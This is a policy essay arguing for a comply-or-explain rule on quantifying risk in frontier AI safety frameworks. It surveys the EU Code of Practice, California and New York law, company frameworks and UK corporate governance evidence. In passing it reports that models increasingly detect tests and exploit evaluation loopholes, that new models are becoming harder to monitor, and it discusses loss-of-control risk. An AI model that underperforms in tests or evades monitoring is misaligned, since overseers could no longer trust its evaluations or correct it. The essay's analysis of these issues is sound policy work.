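# Comply-or-explain requirements for hard-to-quantify risks in frontier AI safety frameworks

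## What the rule would require

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which a developer of the most capable AI models sets out how it will assess and limit the severe harms those models could cause. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 another 13 companies promised to write their own. The frameworks mostly cover catastrophic harms: attacks with chemical or biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can readily stop them. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes four usual parts. Companies identify how a model could lead to catastrophe, test it for dangerous capabilities, decide which safeguards each level of capability calls for, and set up oversight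 so that they keep to the policy.

Most companies express the resulting judgements in words. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria and found no company that published probability or severity scores for its risk scenarios, or that stated its maximum acceptable risk as probability multiplied by severity. A few stated one of the two factors. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, and xAI set a threshold of more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion, but neither stated what probability of such harm it would accept. According to *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), companies often don't make explicit how a test result translates into likelihood and severity. Both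 studies looked at published policies, so some companies may have better estimates in private.

A comply-or-explain rule would change what a company has to publish. The name comes from British corporate governance, where a listed company may depart from a provision of a code if it states why. For AI risk the rule would have two halves:

1. For every risk it identifies, the company publishes a qualitative assessment: a reasoned account, in words, of how the harm could occur, how likely and how severe it is, and what limits it.
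2. For the same risk, the company publishes either a quantification (probability and severity as a number, a range or a distribution) or a justification for not giving one.

Under the first half of the rule, every company must give the account in words, whether or not it has a number. A verbal rating such as "low" satisfies neither half, because it gives a verdict without the reasoning. The duty applies only to risks that the company identifies, so a company could reduce its obligations by identifying fewer. This is plausible, since only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% when Stelling and colleagues assessed whether frameworks gave reasons for leaving out some categories of risk.

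### Kinds of estimate

What the rule would require depends largely on what counts as a number. A quantitative estimate gives values on a measured scale. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) aim for statements of the form "an X% probability of more than $Y in cyber damage a year". A semi-quantitative estimate places the risk in one of several coarse bands. Murray and colleagues describe a scheme by Wisakanto and others that gives each likelihood level a range of odds, so an assessor could choose "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 a year" without defending a specific value within that range. A qualitative estimate uses only words, such as "probability: unlikely, impact: high".

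Under the rule, a band with published odds counts as a quantification because it is a range. A score of 2 out of 5 with no odds behind it does not count, because it is a verbal rating written as a digit. Some estimates are only partly quantified. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure, which puts a number on the probability but describes the severity in words. A company that published an estimate in this form would have to explain only why it gave no figure for severity.

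### Three other rules, and one invented risk

Regulators could instead require numbers for every risk, without the option to explain why one is missing. Campos and colleagues come close to this as a long-term aim. They want companies to state the risk they will accept as probability times severity, and they treat the mixed form as a stopgap.

Regulators could also let the company choose the format of its risk estimates, as the EU does in the code of practice that accompanies its AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* allows quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative estimates, and includes "moderate" among its examples of acceptable estimates.

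Another option is to set numerical limits on test scores without estimating the harm itself. xAI and Magic tend towards this approach. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies by an organisation that tests AI models, singles out both companies for their heavy use of quantitative benchmarks.

Suppose a company has identified the risk that its model helps a criminal group with no specialist staff shut down a regional water utility for a week. The table uses invented details to show the difference in the entry for this risk.

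| Rule | What the company would publish |
|---|---|
| Mandatory numbers | Probability: 0.3% a year (90% interval 0.02% to 3%). Damage: $40 million to $600 million. |
| Free choice of format | Probability: unlikely. Impact: high. |
| Limits on test scores only | The model completed 22% of the tasks in a benchmark on hacking industrial equipment. Our limit is 50%. |
| Comply or explain | Two pages on how such an attack would run, which steps the model makes easier and which safeguards stand in the way. Damage: $40 million to $600 million, from the cost of past outages. Probability: none given. We measured the model's help with four of the five steps, but we have no figure for how many groups would try. Two threat-intelligence firms declined to estimate it. Incident reports from utilities, due in March, should allow a first estimate. |

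The free-format entry is two words of judgement, and no later event could show it to be wrong. The entry under mandatory numbers is far more informative, though a reader cannot tell whether the interval came from a careful model or an afternoon's work by one employee. The test-score entry covers only the AI model and omits the criminals, the utility and the damage, which is why Murray and colleagues object that a capability threshold covers a source of risk and not the risk itself. Only the last entry could be followed up by an outsider, who could ask the two firms or wait for March. But a lazier company could instead write "the science does not yet permit a reliable figure", and the two halves of the rule alone would not prevent this.

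### Why some AI risks resist numbers

The scheme by Wisakanto and others breaks the likelihood of a harmful scenario into three factors, where the vertical bar means "given that":

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

Each factor is hard to estimate for a different reason. The first should come from testing the model, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. This is worse for a numerical estimate than ordinary measurement error, because if a model underperforms in tests, every estimate based on them will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such a failure, if included in the calculation, would outweigh every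 other parameter. A qualitative assessment based on the same tests would err in the same direction, but the error would be harder to see.

The second factor depends on what people decide to do. Attackers study defences and change their targets and methods, so last year's frequency of attempts reflects conditions that have since changed. Few companies commit to watching for such changes. Stelling and colleagues gave 10 of the 12 frameworks a score of 10% or less on monitoring anything outside the model, such as the skills of potential attackers.

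Analysts would normally estimate the third factor, and often the whole product, from past events, but there are hardly any for the worst AI harms. This is partly because frameworks focus on harms that seldom leave a long record. The *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frameworks as most valuable for harms that are severe, large in scale and possibly irreversible. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on that risk. The bound is loose, because thirty years without an event, at a constant rate, are compatible with an annual probability of up to about 9.5% (at 95% confidence), and a new model that helps attackers would change that rate.

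Loss of control fits the formula poorly because there is no misuser. The model's own conduct takes the place of the attacker's decision, so the problem of models recognising tests affects the formula in two places. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) identifies loss of control as a risk for which the relevant historical data do not exist.

Even so, a company can always produce a number by asking ten experts for a probability and publishing the spread. Murray and colleagues use structured questioning of experts because data are scarce. "Cannot be estimated" therefore has to mean that, after a serious attempt, the answers vary so widely, or depend so heavily on one unsupported assumption, that no decision could be based on them. "Has not been estimated" means that nobody made the attempt. If the company publishes only the word "low", a reader cannot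 tell which is the case.

Companies' explanations tend to leave unclear whether they could not estimate a risk or did not try. Cohere left radiological and nuclear risks out of its framework, along with risks from autonomous and self-replicating models, on the ground that studies of them were "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". That describes other people's research and doesn't show whether Cohere tried to estimate anything itself. Cohere also used it to drop the risks altogether, whereas the rule would excuse only the missing number. Google DeepMind set no explicit acceptance criteria for misalignment (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) because its capability levels for that risk were "exploratory". This is candid, but it also leaves unclear what the company had tried. To show convincingly that it cannot estimate a risk, a company would need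 to name what blocked the estimate, what it tried, and what evidence would make an estimate possible.

### The case for numbers and the case against

If a company rates five separate risks "low", nobody can add the ratings up, because "low" could describe probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred. If the risks are independent and each has a 1% chance of occurring in a year, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If each has a 0.01% chance, the total is about 0.05%. Company frameworks mostly avoid this problem by not adding risks up. Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks tend to accept or reject risks one at a time, and that criteria for overall risk are often absent or implicit.

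Numbers also let reviewers compare AI risks with better-studied dangers and check them against a limit. The US aviation regulator requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours, or once in 114,155 years of continuous flying. It could not enforce that limit if manufacturers reported only that such failures were "unlikely". Murray and colleagues argue that a numerical forecast is also much easier to refute than a forecast of a "significant" rise in damage. If a company forecasts a tenfold rise and damage stays flat, reviewers know that something in the model needs correcting.

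This is a strong case, with two qualifications. Much of it comes from one organisation, SaferAI, whose staff wrote or co-wrote the papers by Murray, Campos and Stelling and their colleagues. The point about limits also depends on companies publishing the probability of catastrophe they would accept, which none yet does. Until one does, an estimate of 0.3% cannot be checked against a company's limit.

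Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or to allocate resources. Those uses are also what make numbers attractive. An analyst may publish an interval from 0.02% to 3%, but the board is likely to see only a single figure from the middle of that range.

A second danger is that harms without a number are left out of the total. Some, such as discrimination and violations of human rights, are hard to estimate even in rough bands. The same omission happens within a single risk. Murray and colleagues concede that their choice of cyber scenarios leans towards historically common attacks, that the detail each scenario needed came at the expense of breadth, and that their method probably understates the total where rare events do most of the damage. A company that had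 to produce a figure for every risk would have good reason to model whatever is easiest and present the result as complete.

The two-part rule is meant to keep the benefits of numbers without these problems. Requiring a written account keeps a risk in view even when it has no number, and allowing companies to explain why they gave no figure removes the pressure to invent one. The drawback is that a company can then leave out a figure merely for convenience. Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on how hard it is to omit a figure without a good reason.

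### Who has proposed it

No one appears to have proposed the rule in these words, although parts of it exist. The closest text to the second half is *Measure*, a chapter of the playbook that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote for its AI risk management framework. *Measure* suggests that organisations document the risks they will not measure, "including justification for non-measurement", and distinguishes these from risks they cannot measure. But it only suggests this, does not call for publication, and uses "measurement" to cover any metric of an AI system's trustworthiness, not specifically the probability of harm.

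Campos and colleagues say a developer must justify and document other decisions, namely leaving a known risk out of its assessment or departing significantly from other industries' norms on how much risk is tolerable. The EU AI Office's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included a commitment by companies to "document and explain deviations from rigour in risk assessment" in their reports on each model. It suggested as an indicator the share of those deviations for which the company described the technical details and assessed the effect on its results. A missing number could count as a deviation from rigour, but the draft did not make that link in the commitment itself.

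### Three tests

Duties to explain have a long record in company law, environmental law and the economic analysis of regulation. Three tests allow a comparison between that record and what AI companies now publish.

There is evidence that the comply-or-explain duty makes analysis more rigorous if an organisation found a risk, changed a safeguard or produced an estimate because it had to explain itself. Longer documents are not evidence of this.

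An organisation could game the duty by satisfying it without doing the work. The usual sign is a boilerplate explanation, which would fit any organisation because it gives no reason specific to the case. Alaga and colleagues call it "safety washing" when companies present their frameworks as better than they are. A company can also game the duty by inventing a number. If it writes "0.1%" with no reasoning behind it, it has complied on paper but told the public less than if it had honestly refused to give a figure.

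The accountability test is whether anyone can reject a bad explanation. Someone, such as a regulator, court or investor, must have the information to recognise it as bad and the power to act. Publication alone is useful because it gives critics something to quote, but it does not give them the power to reject an explanation. Passing this test does not guarantee passing the first, because a court can throw out a poorly worded explanation without learning whether the analysis behind it was sound.

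## What the EU Code, state laws and company frameworks require now

The EU, California and New York have each passed a law that requires frontier developers to write down how they assess severe risks. Each law also requires companies to give reasons for some of their decisions, but none requires a company to explain why it didn't put a number on a risk. The EU came closest in March 2025, when a draft of its code of practice instructed companies to quantify risks where they could, but the final version dropped that preference.

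### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A company can show that it meets those duties by signing the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, or by other means. The experts assumed that the Code's Safety and Security chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

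Every signatory with such a model must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of control; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for other risks. This partly closes the loophole of identifying fewer risks. A signatory could not leave loss of control out of its assessment the way Cohere left autonomous models out of its framework.

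For each risk, the company writes scenarios, collects outside information, tests the model and traces how harm could occur. Measure 3.4 then requires it to estimate "the probability and severity of harm". The company may choose the format, from a single word to percentages and euros of damage, and does not have to explain its choice.

This step goes beyond what companies were doing in mid-2025, when most of them compared test results with capability thresholds and never estimated the risk itself. Henry Papadatos, who co-wrote the framework by Campos and colleagues, makes this point in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). But he also says the step "quantifies both the probability and severity of potential harms", which is too generous, because a company that writes "probability: unlikely" has not quantified anything.

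The company also has to justify its estimate to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI models. Measure 7.3 requires a report on each model that contains the results of the risk modelling, the estimates with a justification, and the company's assumptions about how people will use the model. The report also compares the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full capabilities. So the bare entry "unlikely, high" for the invented attack on a water utility would not satisfy the AI Office on its own. The public might see nothing more than that entry, however, because Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish only a summary, with sensitive commercial information removed, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Code therefore comes close to requiring the first half of the two-part rule, the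 reasoned account in words, but the account mostly stays between the company and the regulator.

The AI Office could still try to find out why a company rated a risk "moderate". Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of their justifications for choosing the methods they rely on to comply, and to provide them if the AI Office asks. Companies needn't compile these justifications until asked, and needn't publish them.

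The AI Office might also use Measure 3.4, which requires estimation methods to be at least "state of the art", a term the chapter defines as going beyond best practice. If quantitative risk models improve, officials could argue that a one-word rating no longer meets this standard. That argument would be hard to win while the measure expressly permits qualitative estimates.

### Where the Code does demand reasons

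The chapter is much stricter about decisions than about estimates. Under Measure 1.1, a company's framework must describe and justify the criteria by which it accepts risk. Under Measure 4.1, the company must also justify how its use of those criteria keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. The requirement to justify overall risk matters because Ziosi and colleagues found a habit of judging risks one at a time. A company that has rated four risks "moderate" could defend the total in words, but a careful official would ask why the four together are acceptable.

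When a company decides to go ahead with a model, Measure 7.2 requires its report to give "a detailed justification" for accepting the risks, including the safety margins, and to state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. These conditions are probably the most useful item in the chapter for anyone checking a qualitative assessment. A rating of "low" can be refuted only if the report says what would make it wrong, such as a model of this kind completing an attack on an industrial network without help. If one of the stated conditions comes about, the company must update its report. If it finds that the risks are no longer acceptable, it must restrict the model, withdraw it or add safeguards before proceeding.

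The usual acceptance criterion is a risk tier, a level of risk that the company defines in advance. Tiers must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not reached. Measure 4.1 allows other criteria only if tiers do not suit the risk, and never for the four risks that every signatory must assess. For those four, companies must therefore commit to something measurable, but they measure what the model can do, not the probability of harm. For example, the third draft of the Code placed the unacceptable tier for cyberattacks at a model that could fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state's hackers, for no more than human experts would cost. A company could test for that capability without knowing how often anyone would launch such an attack.

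The chapter uses something very like comply or explain in two other places. It lists security measures for protecting a model from theft, and a company that departs from the list must adopt an alternative and justify in its report how the alternative achieves the same objective. A company that has had no independent evaluator test its model must justify how it met the conditions for going without one. So the drafters knew about the device and chose not to apply it to numerical estimates. The security clause is stricter than ordinary comply or explain because it requires an equivalent alternative as well as a reason for departing from the list. A similar clause for numerical estimates would require a company to show that its written assessment supports the decision to release a model as well as an estimate would have.

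### How the preference for numbers came and went

The European Commission published the second draft of the Code on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025. The final version followed in July. The table compares the four places where the drafts dealt with numbers.

| Provision | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimates | Quantitative or qualitative, as appropriate | In numbers "where possible and appropriate" | Any adequate format |
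| Risk tiers | Capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm or other terms | Similar, with quantitative risk estimates named as an option | Capabilities required; risk estimates may be added |
| Forecasts of when a model will reach a tier | May be ranges or probability distributions | In numbers where possible | May be ranges or probability distributions |
| Safety margins | A margin, in no particular form | In numbers where possible | An "appropriate" margin |

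The preference for numbers therefore appeared in only one draft, where it covered more than the risk estimates. The change to risk tiers may matter more in practice. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would have allowed a company to define its limit as a quantity of expected harm, which is close to what Campos and colleagues want. The final Code allows such a figure only in addition to a capability tier.

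The third draft's provision on risk estimates is the closest the EU has come to the second half of the two-part rule. It required companies to give numbers by default. They had to add a qualitative estimate if the numbers were insufficient, and could use words or a mixture if numbers alone were inadequate for the type of risk. The provision itself did not require companies to explain why they used words, so a company could have decided that numbers were not "appropriate" for loss of control without giving a reason.

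The default was also weaker than it looks, because a company could probably have met much of the provision with benchmark scores. For the main risks, the draft steered companies towards "systemic risk indicators", metrics that track how close a model is to the next tier. It also listed a compilation of test results as one possible output of an estimate, alongside "an X% likelihood of causing €Y in losses".

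The drafters' notes to the third draft show what companies and others were objecting to, though they do not explain a later change. The drafters had removed outcomes from the duty to forecast, leaving only dangerous capabilities, after hearing that outcomes such as widespread economic damage were harder to predict. They had also deleted a provision in the second draft that companies should, where possible, define their tiers on a fixed scale that allowed comparison between companies, because they thought it contradicted the freedom to define tiers in different ways. Both objections apply equally to a preference for probabilities.

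The second draft from the EU AI Office contained numerical targets for compliance. For example, a company was to define an unacceptable tier for 100% of its identified risks and use an average of two kinds of evidence that did not depend on testing the model. The third draft removed all such indicators. According to the notes, this was in most cases because the drafters judged them "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could hit the target without doing the work. One of the removed indicators measured how many deviations from rigour a company had described in detail. A company could have scored 100% on it by attaching the same technical paragraph to every deviation.

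An earlier version of the EU Code required a company's report to the AI Office to match the documents it used internally for the same decision. Some respondents objected, and the drafters wrote in the second draft that the requirement might lead legal departments to insist on strict approval before staff could research systemic risks at all. They withdrew it and asked for the reasoning behind the decision instead. A rule that makes companies publish what they tried before giving up on a number would create a similar problem, because the safest course for their lawyers would be to limit those attempts.

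### What the AI Office can do about a weak assessment

The final Code had no enforcement behind it for its first year. The rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

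On paper, the EU Code passes the accountability test more clearly than anything else now in force. The AI Office receives the full report, with only the redactions that national security law requires, normally by the time the model goes on sale. It can reject a poor justification for accepting a risk and act on the rejection. It would struggle to reject a risk rating just for being verbal, because the Code allows verbal ratings.

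The AI Office has begun enforcement with formal requests for information, the first of which it sent on 24 August 2026. Companies whose models pose systemic risk received an additional set about their duties to assess and reduce that risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers before the regulator, writes that supervision had been very cooperative until August, but that in the requests the AI Office assumed companies had already prepared their documents.

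In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), officials wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. They also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. A published explanation should let anyone ask questions like the one about changed assessments. If a company had listed in advance what would make it revise a rating, officials could compare the incidents with the list.

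The AI Office may not have enough staff to check what it receives. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the office's model evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. A year earlier, the experts who drafted the Safety and Security chapter had called for 100 in the AI safety unit alone. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, complained that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including test results, and to follow up information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary.

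More staff would not fill some gaps. Papadatos points out that the Act covers only models placed on the EU market, so the Code doesn't apply to models a company uses purely for its own research, even though these are a significant source of loss-of-control risk. Papadatos also doubts that the fines will deter companies that already spend far more than they earn. The power to keep a model off the market is probably a stronger deterrent.

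### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it applies safeguards, and how it uses outside assessors. Before releasing a new frontier model, the company must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment.

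The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, through certain routes such as weapons of mass destruction or a model evading its developer's control. The definition sets numerical thresholds for harm but not for likelihood. A company must therefore judge whether a risk is foreseeable and material, but it doesn't have to quantify the likelihood or explain why it hasn't.

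SB 53 does require explanations elsewhere. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If it redacts a published document to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The redaction rule is a modest form of comply or explain, and it gives critics more information than an unexplained omission would. But it applies only to material that exists, so a company that never estimated a probability has less to explain than one that made an estimate and redacted it.

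Only the state attorney general can sue, for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, if a company fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. A company that follows a vague framework gives the attorney general few grounds to sue. The ban on false statements may even encourage vagueness. If a company publishes a probability of 0.1%, the attorney general could later try to show that nobody could reasonably have believed it, while "low" is very difficult to prove false. The law reduces this risk by exempting statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but a cautious legal department might still prefer "low" to a number.

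The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state could then have challenged a company's judgement as well as its paperwork, and a company defending itself would have had to show why the risk was reasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended text, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, omits the prohibition and closely follows California's law. It adds a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and an office within New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The office's staff could at least read the frameworks critically and publish what they find, which a busy attorney general is unlikely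 to do.

### Outside auditors

American companies may soon have to persuade auditors too. In September 2026, several signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include hiring outside auditors.

How much this adds depends on what the auditors have to check. They could readily confirm that a company did what it said it would do, such as consulting the two threat-intelligence firms in the water-utility example. Judging whether 0.3% was a sensible estimate requires specialists in cyberattacks or biology. Companies also hire their own auditors. An auditor's refusal to approve a risk assessment would embarrass a company, but under a voluntary accord it would carry no legal penalty of its own.

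### What companies require of themselves

Because the laws leave the format so open, companies mostly decide in their own frameworks whether to describe risks in numbers or words. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies risks, how it analyses and evaluates them, how it reduces them, and how it governs the process. Overall scores ran from 8% to 35%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

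The scores are low partly because the scoring criteria favour numbers, so a company that thinks probabilities of catastrophe are meaningless will do badly however careful its written reasoning. But by the study's calculation, even a company that copied the best existing practice among its competitors on every criterion would score only 52%. No company in the industry has a good approach to risk tolerance that others could copy.

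Anthropic has since moved furthest towards a published argument. Version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy requires an assessment of the overall level of risk, which Anthropic publishes in periodic Risk Reports, and requires reasons for redactions. This goes further than most frameworks because the company must reach a conclusion about the risk, not just about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. But the conclusion can be entirely in words, and Anthropic's reports rely on ratings such as "very low". The duty to explain redactions doesn't require Anthropic to explain why it gives no probability, for the same reason as in California.

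OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" one could open up unprecedented new routes. The framework includes some numbers besides those in its definition of severe harm. For example, AI that improves itself can reach the Critical level by producing a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. An outsider with access to the company's records could check this. But the test measures the speed of research, and whether faster research would lead to thousands of deaths remains a matter of judgement.

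The same framework has a provision that works somewhat like comply or explain. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements after confirming that the risk landscape has changed. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. The framework gives nobody outside the company the power to reject that judgement.

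In the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, several capability levels depend on whether a model would add to the expected harm on a severe scale, but the framework attaches no figures to this test. Expected harm is normally probability times severity, so DeepMind would need to estimate how much a model changes that product to apply the definition literally. The framework doesn't require DeepMind to publish such an estimate, and without one a reader can't tell whether anyone did the calculation or whether "expected" simply means "likely".

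xAI shows what can go wrong when a company does set numerical limits. Its risk management framework of August 2025 allowed a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted questions, such as those about biological weapons. For loss of control it used a benchmark called MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own apparent beliefs under pressure, and it set the limit at a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2. Both limits are precise, and anyone with access to the model and the test questions could check them. But the first measures how often a model refuses, and 1 question in 20 might be the one that matters. The second would pass a model that lied in 49% of the test cases, and the framework gave no account of how that rate relates to the chance of losing control of anything.

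Under the two-part rule, neither of xAI's limits would count as a quantification, because neither is a probability or a severity of harm. xAI would still have to explain in writing how loss of control could occur, and then give either an estimate or a reason for not having one. That document would be much longer than the one xAI published, and the 50% limit would be difficult to defend in it.

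## The UK Corporate Governance Code

Since the early 1990s, companies listed in London have had to follow a governance code or state publicly why they depart from it. Researchers have read several thousand of these explanations, in Britain and in European countries that copied the system, so there is good evidence on how companies respond to this choice. The requirement changed how companies run their boards, mainly by pushing them to comply with the code, but many of the explanations were poor.

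### A voluntary code and a compulsory statement

In December 1992 a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury reported on how British companies were governed. Polly Peck, BCCI and Robert Maxwell's publishing group had recently collapsed, with large losses for shareholders, employees and creditors. According to Board Agenda's *Governance rethink enforced compliance* (2018), the committee recommended a voluntary code of best practice backed by disclosure. It did not ask for a new law. One provision was that the chairman should not also be the chief executive. A company that departed from a provision was to "identify and give reasons for any areas of non-compliance". *Applying 'Comply-or-Explain'* (Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts, 2009) counts more than fifty countries that later imitated the code.

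The code is voluntary, so a company that makes one person both chair and chief executive breaks no law. However, the listing rules require each annual report to state whether the company complied with every provision throughout the year. If it did not, the report must say which provisions it departed from, for how long and why. Shareholders then judge the reasons. They can question the directors, vote against them or sell their shares, and in theory an unjustified departure will lower the share price.

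This arrangement saves rule-makers a lot of work, since they don't have to foresee every unusual company and no official has to decide whether an explanation is good enough. In 2012 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which maintains the code, rejected the idea that regulators should check explanations, according to *A typology for exploring the quality of explanations for non-compliance* (Shrives and Brennan, 2015).

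### Two reasons for the same departure

One provision in the late 1990s was that a board should name a senior independent director, other than the chairman, to whom people could take concerns. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, quote two companies that had not done so. Reuters wrote in 1999 that it considered "such an appointment to be unnecessary at present". BBA, an engineering group, wrote in 1998 that three non-executive directors had joined in the previous 12 months, and that the board needed time to settle before it chose a senior independent director.

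Reuters' reason is boilerplate that no fact could contradict. An AI company that writes "the science does not yet permit a reliable figure" gives the same kind of reason. BBA's shareholders, by contrast, could check the three appointments and tell roughly when the explanation would stop applying. If the board still had no senior independent director two years later, it would need a new reason.

Arcot and colleagues used this difference to sort explanations, counting one as specific if it contained checkable facts about the company's circumstances and as general if it did not. They did not assess whether the reason made business sense, so the standard for a specific explanation was fairly easy to meet. GlaxoSmithKline met it in 2002 with several paragraphs on why its executives needed 24 months' notice of dismissal when the code recommended a year or less. The company argued that longer contracts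 helped it protect its intellectual property, which may have been true, though they also benefited the executives.

### How often companies explain well

The examples come from a study of 245 non-financial companies in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest companies on the London market. Arcot and colleagues (2010) read the companies' annual reports from the end of 1998 to mid-2004 and checked them against eight provisions. They found 1,576 departures. In 17% of cases the company gave no reason, which broke the listing rule as well as the spirit of the code. That share hardly changed until the last part of the period, which suggests that nobody was enforcing even the compulsory requirement to explain. Of every ten departures, roughly two had no explanation, six had an unconvincing one and two had a genuine one.

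Compliance rose quickly over the same years. The share of companies that kept executives' notice periods to a year or less went from 35% to 80%, and the share with a senior independent director went from 57% to 92%. By 2014, 94% of companies followed the whole code or all but one or two of its provisions, according to the FRC chairman's figures in *More scrutiny on the way for ‘comply or explain’* (Hinks, 2015). This is evidence that a comply-or-explain duty can change how companies behave.

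Arcot and colleagues found that a company typically repeated the same poor explanation every year until it complied. The average explanation improved after 2001, but largely because the companies with the worst explanations were the quickest to start complying, so the improvement is not evidence that companies learned to explain themselves. Of the companies in the sample that stopped following a provision, only one gave a specific reason for a lasting departure.

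Seidl and colleagues classified 708 departures reported in 2006 by the reasons companies gave for them. The sample was the 130 largest listed companies in Britain and the 130 largest in Germany, excluding three. Some companies disclosed the departure without giving a reason. Others gave what the study calls an empty justification. For example, CeWe Color, a German photo company, wrote that its existing practice "is to be maintained". A third group cited their own situation, such as a chairman's resignation through illness or a recent stock market listing. Others objected to the provision itself.

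In Britain, bare disclosures and empty justifications made up almost a quarter of the total, and about half of the explanations referred to the company's situation. In Germany, almost half of the departures had no proper justification, and only about a fifth of the explanations referred to the company's situation. German law at the time required companies only to disclose a departure, while the German code recommended that they give reasons. The gap is consistent with a duty to give reasons improving explanations, but the German code was also only four years old, and the German companies were smaller and more often had a dominant owner who didn't need a public explanation.

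The journal version, *Applying the 'comply-or-explain' principle* (2013), covers 715 departures and treats explanations as tactics for making a company's conduct look legitimate. One tactic is to object on principle, which presents the departure as a criticism of the rule. Large companies were especially likely to do this. Fresenius, a German healthcare group, declined to publish each executive's pay, saying that disclosure would limit its freedom to reward individual performance. But in a study of 150 German companies that Shrives and Brennan summarise, Andres and Theissen (2008) found that companies with above-average executive pay were less likely to disclose it individually.

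Objections on principle can also improve the rules. British companies persistently refused to follow a provision that kept the chairman off the committee that sets executives' pay. The code's drafters eventually accepted the objection and changed the provision. If several AI developers independently gave the same detailed reason for not estimating a risk, regulators would similarly learn something about the limits of current methods.

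In 2009, the shareholder advisory firm RiskMetrics and several partners completed a wider study for the European Commission. It covered 270 listed companies in 18 countries, according to Guberna's *Study on Monitoring and Enforcement Practices in Corporate Governance*. The researchers judged only 39% of 1,141 explanations sufficiently informative, as Board Agenda's *Comply or explain depends on* (2011) reports. British companies were among the best. Regulators and institutional shareholders still broadly supported the comply-or-explain system, according to Corporate Law and Governance's *Europe* (2009), though the study found clear room for better information.

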